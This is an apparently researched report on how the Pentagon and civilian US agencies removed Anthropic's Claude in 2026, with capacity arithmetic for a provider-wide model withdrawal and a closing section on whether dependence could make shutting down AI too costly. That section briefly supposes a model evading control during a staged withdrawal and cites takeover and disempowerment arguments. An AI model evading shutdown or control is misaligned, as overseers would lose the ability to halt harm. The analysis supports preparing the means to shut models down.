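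Complying at once disrupted ordinary work. One Pentagon official said staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. A senior official said losing Claude Code, which was widely used, had frustrated developers, but thought they should not depend on a single tool.

### Using a model after calling it a risk

The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran for at least several weeks after the order. Other parts of government also continued to buy from Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

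Two courts disagreed about whether the government's security concerns were genuine. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply-chain designation of Anthropic, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company. She cited the government's use of Mythos as a sign that its concerns were not genuine. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

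The Pentagon's continued use of Claude is not good evidence that it was insincere. Commanders could believe that depending on Anthropic was dangerous in the long run but that switching Claude off in the first week of a war was worse. Amodei made a similar point from Anthropic's side when he said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat.

The risk the Pentagon described was what Anthropic might do later, so a gradual removal made some sense. If Claude itself had been causing harm, each extra month of use would have added to it. An emergency withdrawal would have left the Pentagon without the model while it did the work that took seven months in 2026.

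### The forecasts and what happened

Officials expected replacing Claude to be difficult well before the order. One told Axios that it would be massively disruptive (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026), and another conceded that other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Estimates of how long the replacement would take varied widely.

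| Date in 2026 | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | People familiar with the dispute | Three months or more before an equally powerful tool was available on classified networks, and perhaps 12 or more to replace the capability |
| 27 February | Hegseth | Six months |
| Mid-March | Senior Pentagon officials | More than a month |
| 19 March | Saunders, a contractor | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system |

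On 1 May, 63 days after the order, the Pentagon announced agreements to put models from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and other companies on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, 195 days after the order, Michael told reporters that about 90% had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. By 5 October, day 220, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, attributes the missed end-of-August deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude.

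The short forecasts were roughly right about when the military would have another leading model, but too optimistic about when it would finish removing Claude. The longest forecast was too pessimistic about the full removal. The military may have hurried approvals because it was at war, or reused parts of earlier approvals. It also already had contracts with Anthropic's main rivals, so it did not have to find new suppliers.

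The 220 days measure how long it took to stop using Claude, which may differ from how long it took to replace it. A team that went back to Excel stopped using the model immediately but may still have had nothing as good months later. Some replacement systems could also have been running on temporary approvals. The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. Finishing the last 10% in under four weeks would be surprisingly quick if it included the most complicated systems, but unremarkable if it consisted of small leftovers.

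### When Maven moved

Maven was the most important of these systems, and the evidence on when it stopped using Claude comes mainly from Michael. He said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would mean July at the latest. If so, the move took about five months at most.

Maven's many users did not all move at the same time. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had already decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven.

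Michael gave no exact date. He had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as quick and easy. If he was right, systems other than Maven caused the Pentagon to miss its August deadline. A cautious withdrawal plan would allow about five months for a system like Maven, even with rival suppliers eager to help.

### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael said the transition had "been great". According to him, troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than either. In March, the IT contractor who spoke to Reuters had called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could have been right at the time, since OpenAI and xAI released new models in between. If the Pentagon stopped installing new versions of Claude after the order, its users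 were also comparing the latest ChatGPT with an older Claude.

From the start of March, the Pentagon had 25 heavy users of AI across five regional commands test models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that there had been less resistance than expected, including from people who had thought they would prefer Claude (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, The Star, 2026). The official would not share scores or rankings. Heavy users are probably better than most people at adapting to a new model, though they also have the most workflows to lose.

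An official who was not involved in Michael's briefing and pays for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. The model may account for little of this difference. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, which had no API access, could not run agents and could not reach the user's inbox. Restrictions like these may make a good model much less useful than an ordinary one with access to the right files.

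No reliable figure exists for the cost of removing Claude. Reuters reported that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that figure covers the whole programme, and rebuilding the parts that used Claude would cost far less. Anthropic has said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Most of that would be sales that went to its competitors, so it shouldn't be added to the cost of withdrawing the model.

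Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the supplier might have fallen behind its rivals. He now wants several companies on the same terms. The experience of other organisations supports him, since the two that reported the least trouble, Lockheed Martin and the Treasury, could both turn to other suppliers. But keeping several models ready takes work, because each needs its own approval, prompts and tests, and the Pentagon would have to keep doing that work even in years when nothing went wrong.

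### Civilian agencies, which had to stop at once

Most civilian agencies moved within days, but they read the order differently. Some took "immediately" literally, while NASA planned to use the full six months. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and other reports show most clearly what the agencies were using.

| Agency | Use of Claude | How quickly it stopped | Reported effect |
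|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Within days | Moved "easily" to OpenAI and Google tools |
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Within days | Older replacement model |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chatbot available to all staff | By 2 March | Staff reported losing chats and code |
| Food and Drug Administration (part of HHS) | Elsa, an internal AI tool | Gradually | Employee feared losing 18 months of work |
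| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summarising, on trial | The same day | None expected |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Planned over six months | None reported |

The Treasury's engineers lost the same kind of tool as the Pentagon's frustrated developers, but they seem to have had a much easier time because they could switch immediately to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. They were also trying Grok. But this account comes from a Treasury spokesman a few days after the order, when it was too early to know whether the new tools had caused problems.

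The order reduced the quality of the State Department's StateChat. The system already supported several models, and a person with direct knowledge of it told FedScoop that the order had proved the value of that design. But the department moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). Anyone asking about recent events without supplying documents would have got worse answers. Staff who had built custom tools on Claude were asked to move them by 6 March, a week after the order. The department could install a newer model later, so the loss of quality may have been temporary.

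The most detailed complaints came from HHS, which had given Claude to all its staff in December 2025. An agency leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that some lost their work. The leader agreed that equivalent tools existed but called the shutdown a waste of government resources. FedScoop reported at the time that an internal email had promised to preserve users' history. These accounts could both be true, because staff may have been unable to open the history the department saved. HHS had switched Claude off "temporarily", so some of the lost work may have reappeared when it restored access.

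HHS staff could use ChatGPT and Gemini from the first day, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The avoidable loss therefore came mostly from the lack of time to export files. Even a day or two of read-only access, with no new requests to the model, would have let staff save their work. A company could offer the same after a safety incident, since old conversations usually do no harm when the model is off.

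The Food and Drug Administration moved more slowly with Elsa, keeping Claude available alongside Gemini for a time and telling staff that Gemini would become the main model. An employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* said nothing could replace Claude for reviewing studies and writing regulatory documents. Speaking while Claude was still working in Elsa, the employee expected the decision to "wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year of teaching reviewers to write prompts. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* suggested that the loss could slow the agency's attempts to speed up drug reviews. Much of what the reviewers had learned about prompts would probably carry over to Gemini, though they would have to learn its particular faults.

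Civilian agencies could not easily see where else they were using Claude, so they shut down the easiest uses to find first. Roughly half of the 20 agency inventories that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite its 100 engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a cybersecurity centre used Claude through another company's product, which accessed the model through Amazon. HHS switched off the staff chatbot but told its divisions to identify other systems that used Claude and plan alternatives, without changing anything yet.

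### The return of Claude to civilian agencies

A court intervened less than a month after the ban on civilian use began. On the day of the order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's central purchasing, removed Anthropic from its catalogue. It also ended a deal that gave agencies access to Claude for $1 a year, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). After Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March, GSA (2026) announced it was restoring Anthropic's earlier status. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official later told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it.

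On 19 October HHS announced that it planned to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, saying that only Claude could meet its needs for chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University. She read the notice as an admission of dependence and questioned whether only one company could supply such general services.

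The claim is better evidence of switching costs than of quality, since HHS had told its staff in March to use ChatGPT and Gemini for much the same work. The notice defined the need as continuing the existing Claude deployment, which by definition no other model could do. HHS had already been through one forced move and preferred a contract without competition to a second move, at least until it could hold the full competition it was planning.

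On 27 October, about three weeks after the Pentagon finished removing Claude, GSA agreed to a new government-wide deal with Anthropic. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase. Because civilian agencies now pay only for what they use, they could keep Claude as a backup to another company's model without paying for a full subscription.

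## Whether other models could take over after a larger withdrawal

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that were still operating and wanted the business. If a serious fault forced one company to switch off all its models for several weeks, all its customers would need a replacement at the same time. The remaining companies would have good models, but they might lack the computing capacity to serve so many new customers.

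### How much extra work the other providers would face

Suppose a provider handles a share *s* of all AI use, and the others together handle 1 − *s*. If that provider disappears and all its customers switch, the others' work grows by:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a provider with 25% of use withdrew, the others would have to handle 33% more work (0.25 ÷ 0.75), and if it had 40%, they would have to handle 67% more (0.40 ÷ 0.60). The increase grows faster than the lost share because the remaining providers also start with a smaller share of use.

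Published estimates of these shares disagree. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. For 2025 it put Anthropic at 40% and OpenAI at 27%. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, based on a survey from around the end of 2025, gave OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending. Both firms are venture capital investors, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI.

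Spending also overstates how much work the expensive models do. Menlo found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of use. Customers therefore paid five to six times as much per unit of use for the other models. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's models handled less than a fifth of traffic in late June.

The answer is different if we count firms instead of money. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 162 firms named their main platform for building agents.

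| Measure | Provider withdrawn | Share | Extra work for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo) | Anthropic | 55% | 122% |
| | OpenAI | 31% | 45% |
| | Google | 9% | 10% |
| Main agent platform (Marshall) | OpenAI | 33% | 49% |
| | Google | 24% | 32% |
| | Anthropic | 11% | 12% |
| OpenRouter traffic, late June | Anthropic | 17.6% | 21% |

For Anthropic, estimates range from 12% to 122%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because Anthropic's models are expensive but its customers are unusually heavy users.

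Whether the remaining providers could replace a withdrawn one depends on how much spare capacity they have. If every provider runs at 80% of capacity, the others can take on 25% more work (20 ÷ 80), which is just enough to replace a provider with 20% of use. In general, the largest share of use that can be replaced equals the fraction of capacity that is idle. If a provider with 40% of use withdrew, the others would receive 167 units of work for every 100 they had before, but could handle only 125.

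Some of that work could wait. The remaining providers could also answer some requests with smaller models. If a smaller model needs a fifth of the computing, moving 31% of all requests to it would reduce the 167 units to 125. Many people would then get slightly worse answers, including customers of providers that had nothing to do with the incident.

### Whether the capacity exists

For most of 2026 the providers had little spare computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated in the spring that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold. It calculated that the newest Nvidia chips could handle all the world's requests if they were short or medium in length, but would struggle with the very long requests that coding agents send. Other providers could therefore absorb displaced office chat much more easily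 than displaced programming.

*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Google could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted, so it capped Meta's use of its Gemini models. Meta used the models to remove scams and harmful content. It told staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark, but few of Google's other customers have a model of their own.

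Customers were still running into limits in November. The analyst Nick Patience cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days. The figures for ChatGPT (37%) and Gemini (32%) matter more here, because most of Claude's customers would move to those services if it were withdrawn.

Chips have since become somewhat easier to rent. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found that rental prices for Nvidia's top chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for clusters under 5,000 chips with modest networking. But running a model needs less networking than training one, so these are roughly the chips providers would look for in an emergency.

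Much of this supply would be too late or too small. Buyers were booking chips for February 2027. Musk, who wanted to rent capacity to run Grok, would consider only chips already switched on. New American export rules had also left about 300 megawatts of computing without tenants. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the 300 megawatts would replace only 5% to 6% of that.

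A much larger reserve is the withdrawn provider's own chips. The formula assumes that they stand idle, but Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies could lend the chips to the remaining providers, the world's computing capacity would not shrink. But the withdrawn provider would still hold the leases and would have to agree. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that either side can end SpaceX's rental contracts on 90 days' notice, which is longer than the withdrawal in this example. Anthropic also runs Claude partly on chips designed by Amazon and Google, and a competitor might need weeks to adapt its software to them.

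The surviving providers could also pause training and use the freed chips to serve customers. This is probably the quickest way to add capacity, because the chips are already running and under their control, but it would delay their next models. The shortage would therefore be worst in the first days and ease over the following weeks.

### What happened when suppliers cut customers off

In late June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API requests from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many requests had been getting through. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* describes how Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others immediately offered free "moving packages". The Guardian's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China* reports that Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens and SenseTime promised staff to help customers move.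 TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024) notes that Baidu's "zero-cost" migration did not cover further training, prompt tuning or custom development, which make up most of the cost of switching.

Many developers looked for another way to reach OpenAI's models. On the day the news spread, Microsoft published a guide to moving to its Azure cloud, which also sold them. The Batch's *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* reports that customers in Hong Kong could use Azure directly, while the guide sent mainland customers to Microsoft's Chinese partner. Jiang's *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* describes seven developers who were still using GPT models through VPNs and third-party services on the first full day of the block.

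Nobody measured how many developers switched. Lu took their willingness to put up with VPNs and unreliable connections as a sign that they thought Chinese models were worse. Some Chinese companies also lacked the chips to serve more users. According to the Guardian, the video company Kuaishou had to limit access to its new video model.

Over a longer period, restrictions seem to have pushed Chinese developers towards open models, which nobody could take away. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counted "forks", the copies developers make of a public project to change it. After American policy announcements, language-model projects from China each gained 0.143 more forks a week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The effect was strongest after limits on chip exports, so this is only indirect evidence about losing access to a model.

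Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, a coding tool, is a better test of capacity. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jared Kaplan as saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also blamed limited computing capacity.

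In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf complained that it had less than a week's notice before Anthropic cut its access to Claude models. Windsurf could buy access to the same models from other companies that ran them, but not enough to serve all its users so soon. It removed direct access for free users, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw other users away from Claude. Six weeks later, after OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf had fallen through, paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

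Windsurf had good substitutes from the first day but not enough capacity, so it gave priority to paying customers. Providers would probably do the same in a larger withdrawal, which would favour a profitable advertising firm over a small clinic unless a government stepped in. Windsurf also had a much easier task than providers would then, since its users could turn to Gemini without competing with the rest of Anthropic's customers.

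### Firms that already pay more than one provider

Many businesses would not have to find a new supplier because they already pay more than one. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October, 44.8% of American businesses in Ramp's payment records paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid some AI provider. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is half of the firms that paid for AI and nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. A panel of larger companies cited by a16z found that about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% used both.

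These firms have already signed contracts with a second provider, and many will have finished its security checks. But a firm that runs its software on Claude and pays for a few ChatGPT accounts in the marketing department has no tested backup. Firms that have built agents on one company's platform may be the hardest to move, because they would have to rebuild the steps and tools around the model as well as replace the model itself. Of the 75 firms in Marshall's survey that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69% had made it their main one, compared with 38% of the 45 that used Anthropic's. This small sample suggests that losing OpenAI would disrupt agents more than losing Anthropic would, even though businesses may spend more on Anthropic.

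The loss would also vary widely between firms. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses, mostly venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Most firms could probably lose a provider for a month with little trouble, but the heaviest users could lose much of their programming capacity, since engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

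### Open-weight models as a reserve

Open-weight models would stay available if a commercial service were withdrawn. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them only about four months behind the leading closed models in the first half of 2026. According to Menlo, their share of use rose from 11% to 19% in a year.

Downloadable models would be a poor substitute if everyone switched to them at once, because they need the same scarce chips. A firm without its own hardware would have to rent it, competing with the providers trying to serve everyone else. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also argues that downloadable models poorly serve buyers who need an accountable supplier, such as one that can sign a contract and answer for failures. Some buyers are not allowed to use leading open models. Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from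 federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that July.

Moving to open-weight models could also undo some of the benefit of the withdrawal, because a provider can screen requests and watch for misuse, while anyone running their own copy can usually remove the safeguards. That may be acceptable if the incident came from a fault in one company's training. But if it came from an ability that any sufficiently strong model would have, a withdrawal might delay public access to that ability by only about four months.

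### Where a failure would spread or endanger people

Most losses so far have been slower or worse work, but in finance one firm's failure can cause another's. A bank that uses a model to check suspicious payments might have to hold thousands of them when the model disappears, and the businesses waiting for that money might miss their own payments. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% already used AI, and a third of their uses came from outside suppliers. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all those the firms named.

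If many investment firms moved to the same replacement model in the same week, their analysis could become more alike, and they might buy and sell together. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named both supplier concentration and this kind of correlation among the main risks in its November 2024 report on AI.

A failure in a hospital would spread less but could hurt people directly. Many common uses have a safe fallback. If note-taking software stops, for example, doctors can write the notes themselves, though this takes time away from patients. The danger is greater if staff have come to rely on a model to catch something they would otherwise check themselves. American hospitals must already have emergency plans for losing access to electronic patient records, and they could add AI tools to those plans and drills. Medical devices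 that run their own specialised software would keep working.

Computer security is different because attackers benefit when defenders lose a model. A company that used the withdrawn model to sort security alerts would examine fewer of them, while attackers could keep attacking with open-weight models. If a wave of attacks caused the withdrawal, defenders would lose their tools when they most needed them. Keeping vetted defenders connected from the start would therefore matter even more than it did in the June 2026 suspension, unless their use was the source of the danger.

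### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators have planned for the loss of a technology supplier in more detail than most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires an exit plan for every outside technology service that supports a critical function. The firm must test the plan, identify alternatives and be able to leave the service without disrupting its business.

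DORA also requires contracts for these services to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That would help in a commercial dispute or a routine retirement, but not after a safety withdrawal, because the supplier would have switched the model off, perhaps under a government order.

The Bank of England's rules fit the emergency better. In a 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing, its Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's sudden failure, as well as an orderly one. Separate rules require each firm to decide how long an important service could be disrupted before the harm became intolerable, and to show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. After the 19-day suspension in June 2026, it is hard to argue that losing a leading model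 for weeks is implausible.

Each firm makes these plans as if it were the only one leaving its provider. Suppose ten banks each send 10 units of work to one provider, and all plan to move to a second provider with room for 30 more units. Each bank's plan could pass a test on its own, but together the banks would bring 100 units. No bank can see this problem from its own records. Regulators could, because DORA requires firms to report their technology contracts, and the reporting form asks whether they have identified an alternative supplier and who it is.

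A stress test of the whole sector would show the shortage directly. Regulators would ask every firm to assume that one provider was unavailable for four weeks and to say where it would send its work, then add up how much work each remaining provider would receive. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

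Regulators also have less direct power over AI developers than over cloud companies. The EU's first list of critical technology suppliers to finance, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks use models through those clouds, so regulators can examine that part of the service. But a cloud company can't keep a model running if the model's developer has to withdraw it everywhere.

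### Whether dependence will make a shutdown too costly

Some writers think that withdrawing advanced AI will eventually do so much harm that nobody will do it, however dangerous the systems are. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought an early version of this argument to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who warned that people could come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

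In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that firms and governments will keep replacing human work with AI because those that refuse will fall behind. The spending figures are consistent with this. Menlo estimates that businesses' spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year, and that agents now generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

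The next claim is that the alternatives to AI will decay because firms stop maintaining old systems, experienced staff lose practice, and new staff never learn the work. The evidence is mixed, since some people who used AI later did better without it. But a hospital or power company could be in trouble even if only a few essential jobs had no one left who could do them.

The danger may also become clear only after the dependence has grown. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can change a technology easily while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is obvious, change is slow and expensive. In the worst case, the fault affects many companies' models, so switching between them doesn't help. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines a world so automated that it could not recover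 if many AI systems failed together.

Whoever decides on a withdrawal must accept a certain and immediate loss to prevent an uncertain one. The company also risks losing customers permanently, because so many of them already have an account with a competitor. These ready substitutes reduce the harm to customers and society but make a withdrawal more expensive for the company, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

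The weakest step in the argument is the move from "costly" to "too costly to carry out", because withdrawal can happen in stages. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of responses, from restricting particular users or functions to shutting a model down. It advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to establish in advance with the firms that build on them that such steps are allowed. A provider might first stop unsupervised agents, then close public access, and keep vetted hospitals connected until they had switched to an alternative. Staging works well if the danger comes from certain uses, but badly if the model itself is evading control, because each extra day gives it more time to act.

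Fallbacks can also stop the cost of withdrawal from growing. Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to favour technologies and decisions that are easy to reverse. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that governments should build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use before they need them. A firm that pays for a backup also helps others, because it will be less likely to need scarce capacity in an emergency. Firms will therefore tend to spend too little on backups unless customers or regulators insist, as financial regulators already do. A second AI provider is no use, however, if both providers' models have to be withdrawn. The only backups then are older software and people who still know the work.

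If the danger is great enough, the remaining answer is to accept the cost. A shutdown is worthwhile when:

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the shutdown

Suppose that switching off every leading model for a month would cost the world $200 billion, and that the disaster this is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion. The shutdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. For a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity, a much smaller reduction would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, and the cost will rise as people depend more on AI, but it would have to rise enormously before a shutdown stopped being worthwhile in the worst cases.

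Even if a shutdown would be worthwhile, no one might order it in time. The Boeing 737 MAX is a partial precedent. Regulators let it keep flying after its first fatal crash in October 2018 and grounded it worldwide only after a second in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the plane stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. The grounding was a heavy burden on airlines and passengers, but the plane was a small part of the world's fleet and other aircraft could cover most of its routes. Regulators deciding whether to shut down a widely used AI provider might have as little evidence as aviation regulators had after the first crash, and far less spare capacity to replace what they shut down.
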